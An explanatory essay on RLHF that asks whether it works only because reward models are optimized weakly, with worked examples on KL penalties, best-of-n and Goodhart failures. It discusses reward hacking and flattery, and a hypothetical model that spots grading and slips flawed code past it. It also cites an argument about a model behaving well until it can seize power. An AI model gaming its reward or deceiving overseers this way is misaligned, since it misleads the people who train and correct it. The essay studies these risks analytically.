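# Does RLHF Work Only Because the Reward Model Is Optimized Weakly?

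## How RLHF trains a model and what limits the training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The technique began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to story continuations and summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the three-stage recipe that became standard and named the resulting models InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters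 to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, some with other kinds of reward, as Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

RLHF's success is puzzling because the reward model is an imperfect imitation of human judgment, learned from a limited sample of comparisons. Training that raises the reward model's score for long enough should eventually exploit its mistakes and amplify them. One explanation of why RLHF works anyway is that it optimizes the score only weakly. Whether that is right depends on how training raises the score and what limits the increase.

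### Example answers, comparisons and the reward model

A pretrained language model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call that distribution the *policy*.

The first stage of the InstructGPT recipe is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate the responses. The later stages start from this fine-tuned model.

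Next come the comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number r, the score. To turn pairs into scores, developers assume a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exp(r), this becomes

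P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of one point means that a person should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of four points means about 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the example answers. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

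On ordinary pairs, a reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. The labelers who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of new labelers 70% of the time. But an average over ordinary pairs can hide errors on unusual ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested reward models on odd summaries built by hand. Some were summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, with "What should I do?" added to the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. The larger one mostly scored the original higher, but in about 40% of cases it favored a post's title written twice over the same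 title written once. It also undervalued brevity. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 66% of the time. A policy that writes ordinary summaries will seldom repeat a title, but it might start to if it is trained for a high score.

### The objective and its solution

In the last stage, the fine-tuned model receives a prompt (InstructGPT used about 31,000) and writes an answer, which the reward model scores without a person reading it. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

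If the score were all that counted, nothing would hold the policy to normal prose. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, and the training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over answers drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In a post on measuring optimization, OpenAI gives the example of drawing answers from the reference model until one falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the reference model. It is one nat if that probability is 37%, and ten nats if the reference model would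 hit the set about once in 22,000 tries.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the model it started from. Implementations apply this penalty at each token, while the reward model scores only the complete answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, which is the reason that matters for weak optimization.

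Published values of β look small, but they mean little by themselves, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used 0.05, and 0.0325 with its largest reward models. Even at a fixed β, Ziegler and colleagues found that repeated runs could end at quite different distances. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance of 6 or 10 nats and used a controller that raised β when the distance was above the target and lowered it when the distance was below.

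The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues already stated in 2019:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π_opt, gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by the total Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π_opt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β · KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π matches π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

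Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread failed to rise, and only three answers are possible. The vague answer lists things that can go wrong in baking. The useful answer suggests that the yeast was dead and explains how to test it. The showy answer is long and confident and cites studies that do not exist. The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, respectively, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4. The first two scores are correct, but the reward model badly overrates the showy answer, whose true worth is −1.

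| | Vague | Useful | Showy | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| β = 4 | 64% | 34% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| β = 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 0.75 | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 3.95 | 3.72 | −0.85 |

At β = 4 the formula multiplies the showy answer's weight by less than three, and the policy improves a little. At β = 0.5 it multiplies that weight by almost 3,000. The reward model's score increases with each row of the table, while true worth rises slightly and then collapses. *Overoptimization* is the stretch where the score keeps rising but true worth falls.

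The penalty holds back answers that the reference model rarely gives, whether they are good or bad. If the showy answer had one chance in a million under the reference model instead of one in a hundred, its share at β = 0.5 would be about 0.1%, and the same flaw in the reward model would have done almost no damage. But if the useful answer had been the rare one, the penalty would have held it back just as firmly. The penalty therefore works well when the reference model seldom writes the answers that the reward model overrates and already writes decent answers often.

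### The solution as a Bayesian update

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the new evidence for it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for π_opt has the same form, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that it should be read this way. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. A large β therefore treats the reward model's scores as weak evidence.

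They first argue that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. This would happen even with a flawless reward model, so the collapse is a separate problem from reward error. The penalty prevents it by changing the goal from finding the best answer to matching a distribution of answers. Korbak and colleagues also point out that reward maximization degenerates without the divergence term, while methods that minimize a divergence without using reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that RLHF's success is due more to the divergence term than to reward maximization.

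That is close to the weak-optimization explanation, but it isn't the same claim. The Bayesian reading defines the target, but whether the target is any good depends on the evidence. In the bread example, the posterior at β = 0.5 is a correct update on bad evidence. The reading also describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues could compute the optimum for one artificial task, and their policy still fell well short of it after the two million samples of a normal run. Finally, the reading requires a penalty, because there is no posterior when β is zero.

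### Distance from which model?

Ziegler and colleagues measured distance from a pretrained model, which for the story tasks had some extra training on books. Most later work, including that of Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, measures it from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the common choice. A policy 5 nats from this fine-tuned reference may be much further from the pretrained model, because the penalty doesn't count the change made by fine-tuning. Weak optimization of the reward is therefore compatible with a large total change in behavior, some of it caused by training on the example answers.

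InstructGPT's training also included updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text, because the model had become worse at some standard language tasks without them. The term that produces these updates preserves skills but does not measure distance from any model.

PPO also restrains how much the policy changes in each update, relative to the policy just before it. This limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, which penalizes distance from the reference model. Many small updates can still take the policy far from that model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran most of their experiments with the KL penalty set to zero and only the per-update limit in place. Distance from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the per-update limit slows the drift but does not bound it. Lambert reports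 in *Lecture 10* of the same course that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools have dropped the penalty toward a reference model and control only the drift between recent versions of the policy.

### Choosing the best of n answers

A developer can also optimize against a reward model without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n sampling*, the developer leaves the model's parameters unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score. This crude method can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, a question-answering system, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the system could visit many more web pages over 64 attempts.

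Its distance from the reference model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times as much computing and adds only about four nats, so best-of-n at a practical n optimizes weakly.

Researchers long treated the formula as an equation, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most give the better answer every time, a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bread example behaves the same way. The showy answer wins whenever it appears among the samples, which happens about 4% of the time at n = 4, 47% at n =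 64 and almost always at n = 1,000. By then the true divergence is 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. The paper also shows that the formula is nearly exact when no single answer is likely enough to turn up twice among the n samples. The error therefore hardly matters for long answers, since two independently written paragraphs almost never match word for word, but it can matter for one-word answers, which repeat more often.

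Best-of-n also differs from the penalized objective in using only the reward model's ranking of answers, not the size of their scores. If the reward model had scored the showy answer 400 instead of 4, best-of-n would pick it exactly as often, but the exponential in π_opt would give it nearly all the probability at any β in the table. Both methods favor an overrated answer, but once that answer ranks first, the size of the error matters only under the penalized objective.

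For this reason and others, the same KL divergence does not produce the same gain in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for comparable gains, and they advise against comparing the two by KL. The reward model's score was a better basis for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found something similar. At equal average reward, people rated the two kinds of output about equally, although the PPO policy had moved further. KL is therefore a reliable measure of how weakly a reward model is optimized only within a single method.

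### Stopping early

The simplest restraint is to end training early. A reinforcement learning run produces a sequence of policies, each usually a little further from the reference model than the last, and a developer can keep any of them. *Early stopping* means keeping one from before the reward model's score levels off. The developer may choose it by asking people to judge samples from several saved versions or by setting a ceiling on divergence. Running out of budget before the score levels off also counts. The policies of Ziegler and colleagues that fell short of their optimum had in effect stopped early without anyone deciding that they should.

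In theory, early stopping and the KL penalty do different things. The penalty changes the optimum. With β above zero, the best policy lies at a finite distance from the starting model, and an optimizer run for long enough would settle there. Early stopping leaves the optimum unchanged and ends training before the policy reaches it. Gao and colleagues compared the two in an experiment where a large reward model stood in for human judgment. At a given distance from the starting model, the quality of the answers was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner, an effect they call akin to early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings, and it comes from one setup. If it holds more widely, the penalty does not specifically steer a policy away from a reward model's errors, and it helps only by keeping the policy closer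 to the starting model.

### Four ways for a score to go wrong

These restraints guard against what is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name covers several mechanisms, and small distances do not help equally with all of them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

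*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Every score is part quality and part luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. The top scorer of 64 answers to a question is probably good, but it probably also uses a phrase that the labelers happened to like, so its quality tends to be lower than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of this effect when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means higher quality on average, so this kind of noise can't make answers worse as optimization continues.

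*Extremal* failure can make quality decline. It occurs when the score tracks quality among ordinary answers but not among unusual ones. Suppose that the answers in the training comparisons run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer one is usually better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and a policy optimized hard against it writes 2,000 words in reply to a yes-or-no question. Gao and colleagues report seeing such over-long answers in other experiments, and they expect extremal failure to be the main cause of the declines they measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, observes that typical answers avoid the problem, which starts when optimization leaves the typical range. The KL penalty, early stopping and small n all work by keeping answers typical, so they should help most against extremal failure.

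In *causal* failure, the reward model rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Well-researched answers tend to contain citations, so a reward model may learn to score citations highly, but adding citations to an answer doesn't make it better researched. The showy answer about bread is an example of causal failure. It shows why keeping the policy close to the reference model is only a partial defense, since a policy can add a dubious citation to an otherwise normal paragraph without becoming very unusual. How far this moves the policy from the reference model depends on how often the reference model already does it.

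*Adversarial* failure requires an agent with its own aims that acts on its knowledge of the measure. For example, a model might recognize when a reward model is grading it and write code that looks clean to the grader but contains a flaw that serves the model's aims. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for this and cautioned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Today's models are far stronger. A small KL divergence is also least reassuring for this kind of failure because, as Gao and colleagues note, a tiny but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially while adding little divergence. Changing one line in a long program, for instance, may add very little divergence but introduce a serious flaw.

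## The argument that RLHF succeeds because optimization is weak

Extremal failure suggests a simple account of why RLHF works. The account often comes with a conclusion about what RLHF has achieved, and the whole argument then has four parts:

1. A reward model predicts human judgment well only for answers like the ones people compared to train it.
2. The KL penalty, early stopping and small n keep the policy's answers in that range.
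3. Without these restraints, training would carry the policy out of the range and its answers would get worse.
4. So the good behavior of RLHF-trained models is no evidence that they have learned human values.

The argument partly assumes that the reward model judges ordinary answers well, which isn't always true. Lambert notes that preference data can put too much weight on being supportive or confident and too little on being accurate. A reward model that perfectly predicted the preferences in such data would favor flattery even in ordinary replies. Restraints on optimization limit how far a policy moves toward flattery, but they can't keep it away from an error that is common in the training data.

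### What success is evidence of

The claims about the reward model and the restraints describe how training works. The conclusion about values is inferred from them, and it could be false even if they are true.

The inference is partly sound, because success under weak optimization is a poor test of a reward model, as the bread example shows. A perfect reward model would score the showy answer at −1 instead of 4. When optimization is weak (β = 4), training on the perfect scores raises average true worth from 0.28 to 0.34, and training on the flawed scores raises it to 0.31. A developer who saw only one of these results could hardly tell which reward model had produced it. When optimization is stronger (β = 0.5), training on the perfect scores raises average true worth to 0.75, while training on the flawed scores lowers it to −0.85.

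But a poor test still provides some evidence, unless success is equally likely either way. Suppose weak training gives good results 95% of the time when the reward model has captured what people want, and 80% of the time when it is a rough imitation. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing a success, put the probability that the model has captured what people want at 54%.

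The conclusion also assumes that any values in the trained model came through the reward model. Pretraining text is full of people explaining what they think is right, fair or kind, so a model might acquire a good grasp of human values before RLHF begins. RLHF would then only need to make the model act on it. In that case, the model could have learned human values even if optimization was weak and the reward model was bad outside a narrow range.

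Strongly optimizing a good reward would not guarantee good behavior either. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, argues that even with perfect feedback, a model that planned to behave well until it had a chance to grab power would probably succeed. Such a model would earn high scores throughout training. Shlegeris thinks that building very powerful AI with RLHF and unaided human raters would probably go badly, but expects good plans to include some form of fine-tuning on an overseer's judgments.

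Alignment researchers still disagree about whether the good behavior of later chat models should change anyone's mind. Some had expected RLHF to work until models became too capable for humans to supervise, so its continued success doesn't surprise them. Others reply that many of the stranger failures once feared have not appeared, and that some models behave well in situations far from their training. The second point seems stronger to me, because weak optimization of a locally accurate reward gives no particular reason to expect good behavior in unfamiliar situations.

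### Karpathy's "just barely RL"

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known statement of the mechanical claims in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). He compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning. Karpathy imagines training it by RLHF instead. People would pick the board position they liked better from each pair, a reward model would be trained on perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

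Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. A position that looks good may not lead to a win. Worse, training would soon lead to bizarre positions that the reward model scored very highly because nothing like them had appeared in its training data. Language models have the same problem. After too much RLHF, a model may answer many prompts with a string of repeated "the"s, which the reward model for some reason rates as excellent. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the next run will produce others, so they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

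This is a practitioner's testimony, without measurements. The number of steps is a rough guide to optimization pressure, because the size of a step depends on the training settings. The comparison with Go also changes both the length of training and the kind of reward. AlphaGo trained for longer than RLHF can, which was safe because its reward was exact. Lambert agrees about the cause, calling overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. That means a decline must come eventually, but it doesn't show whether developers usually stop just before it or long before.

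In Karpathy's account, the restraints on optimization keep RLHF from going wrong but don't produce its benefits. His favorite explanation for the benefits is that judging is easier than writing. An average labeler would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, so comparisons can teach a model things that example answers can't. He adds that a strong enough reward model can detect when a language model makes things up and penalize it.

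He also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown full-strength reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain. Reasoning models soon relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best where answers are clearly right or wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, Karpathy later called reward functions in general unreliable and easy to game, but still rated reinforcement learning above training on example answers alone.

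### Does reinforcement learning break a link that filtering keeps?

Repeated "the"s are easy to spot, but in the discussion under Shlegeris's post, the researcher davidad described a failure that is harder to see, in which human raters prefer an impressive fabrication to an honest "I don't know". In text written by people, sounding well reasoned tends to go with being coherent and consistent with other information, and a pretrained model preserves some of that correlation. Reinforcement learning rewards sounding well reasoned and may break the correlation. Filtering, which draws answers from an unchanged model and keeps those that raters like, preserves it. If davidad is right, the method of optimization matters as well as its strength.

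Shlegeris accepted the points about raters and pretraining but was unsure about the rest. With a KL penalty, the best policy only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, much as filtering does. Shlegeris saw no general reason for this to cause more trouble than best-of-n. Which method does worse at a given score depends on how scores and true value are jointly distributed. Shlegeris wasn't fully satisfied with this reply because it relies on the penalty. Learning that InstructGPT had used a penalty toward the original model, in addition to PPO's per-update limit, improved davidad's view of RLHF only slightly.

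An example from Erik Jenner, another participant, helps show which claims are right. In it, the score X and the quality Y are normally distributed and positively correlated. Picking the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 will usually give a high Y too. If the correlation is 0.5, the chosen pair's X will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above its mean, and its Y will be 1.62 above its own. But training could instead change the distribution so that a typical X is that high. If it does so by raising only the mean of X, Y does not improve.

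The KL penalty discourages this shortcut. Moving the average of X by 3.24 and leaving Y alone gives a KL divergence of about 7.0 nats. Moving X by 3.24 and Y by 1.62 gives about 5.3 nats, and the formula for the best policy produces this second shift. Shlegeris's reply therefore holds in this example for a policy that reaches the penalized optimum. The worry remains for training without a penalty and for training that ends away from the optimum, as real runs can.

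But a single huge scoring error hurts the penalized objective more than best-of-n, and in an example from a commenter named LawrenceC, no value of β works well. The example has a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model scores at 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000 candidates, so the adversarial one turns up about once in 10,000 draws. Under the penalized objective, if all the sentences start out equally likely, β must exceed about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence below half of the output. At that β, a normal sentence scoring 100 gains only 1.4% in weight over one scoring 0, so the policy learns almost nothing useful.

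### Marks's three submodules

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which reinforcement learning does much worse than filtering. A model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. They produce normally distributed amounts a, b and c, with positive averages. Three weights that add up to one determine how much each submodule contributes:

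truth = w_A · a + w_B · b

persuasiveness = w_A · a + w_C · c

Raters can measure only persuasiveness. The sums for truth and persuasiveness both contain a, so the more persuasive of the model's original outputs are also truer on average, and filtering for persuasiveness raises average truth. In this example, reinforcement learning changes only the submodules' weights, putting all the weight on A or C, whichever is more persuasive on average. The output is still true if that is A, but average truth falls to zero if it is C.

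For example, suppose the weights start out equal, a, b and c each have a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 1, 1 and 2. The original outputs then average 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Those with a persuasiveness of 2 average 1.17 for truth, though only about one output in 60 is that persuasive or more. Reinforcement learning raises average persuasiveness to 2 but lowers truth to 0.

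Marks doubted that the example was a good model of real RLHF. The imagined network can only mix three fixed submodules, so it can't represent the distribution that training with a KL penalty would aim for, whereas real networks are much more flexible. Best-of-n also doesn't fail in the example, but it does overoptimize in experiments, so something else must cause the overoptimization there. Marks still thought the example conveyed that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever causes high scores, while filtering uses only what correlates with them.

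Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, objected that the weights prevent the model from increasing truth and persuasiveness at once, and that filtering does better because it draws many samples and keeps the best. Marks thought the kind of distribution the network could represent was the more important limit, but both were most uneasy about the assumption that a model's abilities compete for a fixed amount of capacity. Without evidence that real models work this way, the example shows that the failure davidad described is possible, but not how common it is.

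Jenner raised the possibility that filtering seems safer only because people almost never filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model's scores. LawrenceC pointed out that reinforcement learning readily finds answers 30 nats from the original model, which best-of-n filtering would need about ten trillion samples to match, and doubted that filtering on that scale would be safe.

### A reward that withstands more optimization

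People who accept that every learned reward eventually breaks still disagree about whether RLHF is progress. One side judges a reward by how much optimization it withstands before producing unintended results. Hand-written rewards often break early or are very hard to write. In OpenAI's early work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, and did it more gracefully than one trained with a reward function that took two hours to write. By this standard RLHF is an advance, and better feedback could extend it. The important question is then whether rewards can withstand enough optimization to train AI for the work people want from it, such as automating much of alignment research.

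The other side argues that RLHF makes no progress on specifying what people want. Rewarding a learner when a person approves is one of the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning, and animal trainers have long done it. RLHF does not specify what people should approve of, and a system that could fool them would still earn the reward. On this view, a reward that fails later still has the same defect.

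The two sides are studying different questions: how far a reward can be optimized, and what happens in the limit. The first is more relevant to today's products because they use weak optimization, but we can't infer the limiting behavior from weak optimization.

### Why weak optimization cannot be the whole explanation

Consider a reward model whose scores have nothing to do with quality. Among the reference model's answers to a prompt, let quality q and score r be statistically independent. Average quality under the best policy is then

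average of [q · exp(r/β)] / average of exp(r/β) = average of q

where all the averages are over the reference model's answers. Because q and r are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the exponential terms cancel. The policy is exactly as good as the reference model at every β. Best-of-n gives the same result at every n, since choosing by r amounts to choosing at random with respect to q.

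The reward model in the bread example could give 4 points to answers with an even number of letters and 0 to the rest. If half of each kind of answer (vague, useful and showy) qualifies, training will favor those answers, but average true worth will stay at 0.28 however weak or strong the penalty is.

Weak optimization alone therefore can't make answers better. Any improvement over the reference model has to come from a link between score and quality, and the restraints can only protect that link. So the claim that "RLHF works only because optimization is weak" can mean at most that weak optimization is necessary for RLHF to work. InstructGPT's win over the original GPT-3 doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution, because InstructGPT was also trained on example answers. Isolating it requires showing that the trained policy beats its own fine-tuned reference model.

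### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is that the reward model is accurate enough where developers use it. Reward models already predict labelers' choices about as well as other labelers do, so there may be little left to gain on ordinary answers. Lambert agrees with Karpathy that judging is easier than writing, and extends the point to AI models that help collect the comparisons. This explanation overlaps with the weak-optimization account, because the restraints on optimization help determine where the reward model gets used. The two differ on how far developers could relax those restraints before anything went wrong. If the reward model is accurate over a wide range, they could relax them considerably.

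Another possibility is that the reference model supplies most of the good behavior, with knowledge from pretraining and an assistant's way of responding from the example answers. If so, RLHF only has to make good answers more frequent, which takes little optimization. But a model trained on the internet has also learned how people flatter, bluff and persuade. A policy that stays close to the reference model can therefore still exploit raters' predictable mistakes, and staying close may even make this easier.

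The remaining alternative explanation is that RLHF works because of fresh feedback. A reward model needs to be right only about the answers the current policy gives. When the policy begins to exploit an error, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people compare, and the updated reward model penalizes them. Each round permits a little more optimization, so the policy could eventually change a great deal without ever being optimized strongly against any one reward model. Lambert says that getting the most out of human data involves training in repeated rounds. Karpathy's objection, that each repair leaves other errors to find, is about the amount of labeling required. The process is practical if one correction generalizes to many similar errors. But if people have to correct most errors one by one, they may need more labels than anyone can collect, especially once models attempt work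 that people find hard to judge.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens when a developer changes one part of the process and leaves the rest alone.

| Main reason for success | Loosen the restraints | Improve the reward model | Renew the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak optimization | Quality soon falls | The fall comes later | The fall comes later, until the policy moves on |
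| Accurate reward model | Quality keeps rising for some time | Larger gains at the same distance | Little change at first |
| Good reference model | Little further gain, then a fall | Little change at small distances | Little change at small distances |
| Fresh feedback | Quality falls if the labels are old | Gains fade as the policy moves | Quality keeps rising as the policy moves further |

The most obvious test is to loosen the restraints on optimization. In summarization, people liked the results less once training went past a certain point. But every explanation allows for an eventual decline in quality, so it is more informative to compare where quality peaks with where developers normally stop. A peak just beyond the usual stopping point would favor the weak-optimization explanation, while a peak far beyond it would suggest that the reward model is accurate.

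The damage may also depend on which restraint is loosened. Lambert states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, but Gao and colleagues found that quality at a given distance was the same whatever the penalty. If Lambert is right, weakening the penalty should do more damage than training longer to reach the same distance, while the two should do equal damage if Gao and colleagues' result holds generally.

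A developer could test the role of the reference model by keeping the reward model fixed and starting from reference models of different quality. If the final policy's quality comes mostly from the reference model, the final policies should differ about as much as their starting points did. A random reward would be a useful control, because improvement under it could not come from information about human preferences and would point to some other effect of the training procedure.

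All of these tests need a judge of quality, and the choice of judge can hide the failure the tests are meant to detect. In the 2022 discussion, davidad distinguished the learned reward, a person's quick approval, and the verdict a whole research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. Most experiments can reveal a gap between the learned reward and quick approval, but davidad was more concerned about the gap between quick approval and the research group's verdict. A policy that became steadily better at producing convincing falsehoods would pass a test judged by quick approval, however strongly a developer had optimized it.

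## Theory: why some optimization of a flawed reward helps and more of it harms

Since a score unrelated to quality leaves answers as good as they were, any gain depends on how score and quality vary together. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula. For a single prompt, if a policy reaches the penalized optimum for a score r, average quality q changes by

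change in q = Cov(q, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the reference model's answers. A covariance is positive when answers that are above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other.

By the same mathematics, each small increase in 1/β, which loosens the penalty, changes average quality by that increase times the covariance of q and r among the answers the policy gives at that point. Average quality therefore rises while the policy's higher-scoring answers tend to be its better ones, peaks when the covariance reaches zero, and falls once the covariance is negative.

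In the bread example, the covariance starts at 0.16. As β falls, true worth rises from 0.28 to about 0.32 near β = 2.3, when the policy is only 0.06 nats from the reference model, then drops back to 0.28 by about β = 1.4. At β = 1 the covariance is −0.86, because the showy answer, which has the highest score and the lowest worth, now makes up over a quarter of the output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in the reward enters through exp(error/β), so its effect grows exponentially as the penalty loosens.

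Not every error turns the covariance negative, though.

### Independent noise

In the simplest model of a flawed reward, the score is the true value X plus an error Z that is independent of X among the reference model's answers. The weight exp((X + Z)/β) equals exp(X/β) times exp(Z/β). Because of the independence, the second factor cancels when we compute the average of X under the best policy, as the random score's exponential did. The average true value is therefore the same as with a perfect reward model at the same β.

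True value also never falls as the penalty loosens. X and Z stay independent under the new policy, so the covariance of X with X + Z is the variance of X, which can't be negative. The argument holds only if the averages of the exponentials are finite, and very heavy-tailed errors would make them infinite.

If X and Z are both normally distributed, we can also say how much of the apparent gain is real. Reweighting a normal variable by exp(x/β) raises its mean by its variance divided by β and leaves its spread alone. The true value therefore rises by Var(X)/β and the score by (Var(X) + Var(Z))/β, which gives

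true gain = score gain · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, this gives the halving that Gao and colleagues calculated. Best-of-n has the same ratio, because the expected true value of an answer is linear in its score.

Suppose both variances are 1 and a developer picks the best of 64 answers. On average, the winner's score is 3.3 points above the mean and its true value is 1.7 points above. With a perfect reward model, the winner's true value would be 2.3 points above the mean, so the developer still gets about 71% of the available improvement.

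### Diminishing returns to distance

Even with a perfect reward, each additional nat of optimization yields a smaller gain. Suppose the true reward X has average μ under the reference model and is *sub-Gaussian* with spread σ. This means the average of exp(t(X − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t, so the tails are roughly no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

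The bound on the gain follows from the solution of the penalized objective. No policy's average reward minus β times its divergence can exceed β · log Z. Taking X − μ as the reward and writing K for the policy's divergence, we get

gain − βK ≤ β · log Z ≤ σ²/(2β)

Hence the gain is at most βK + σ²/(2β). This holds for any policy and every positive β, so we may choose the β that makes the limit tightest, σ/√(2K). The result is

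gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The first half nat can improve the reward by up to 1σ. An improvement of 2σ takes at least 2 nats in total, 3σ takes 4.5, and 4σ takes 8. Better answers are further out in the tail of the reference model's outputs, and each step outward lowers the probability by a larger factor than the one before.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, used this inequality to explain why several experiments had found gains that grew with the square root of the divergence. Mroueh takes the inequality from a 2013 textbook on concentration inequalities. A better training algorithm can't push gains past this limit. They could exceed it only if the reference model already produced excellent answers more often than a sub-Gaussian tail allows.

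When rewards are normally distributed, the best policy reaches the limit exactly, but actual training may fall short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best achievable score at each divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout, but PPO and two other training methods stayed well below it.

Noise further increases the divergence needed for a given gain. When half the score's variance is noise, half of the divergence goes into favoring answers that score high only because of noise, so matching the gain from a perfect reward takes twice as many nats.

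The inequality also implies that true reward can fall by at most σ√(2K), but this still allows a large fall at ordinary distances. At 6 nats, the lower of the two targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, the limit is about 3.5σ. If quality were normally distributed, the average answer could then be as bad as one that the reference model gives about once in 4,000 tries.

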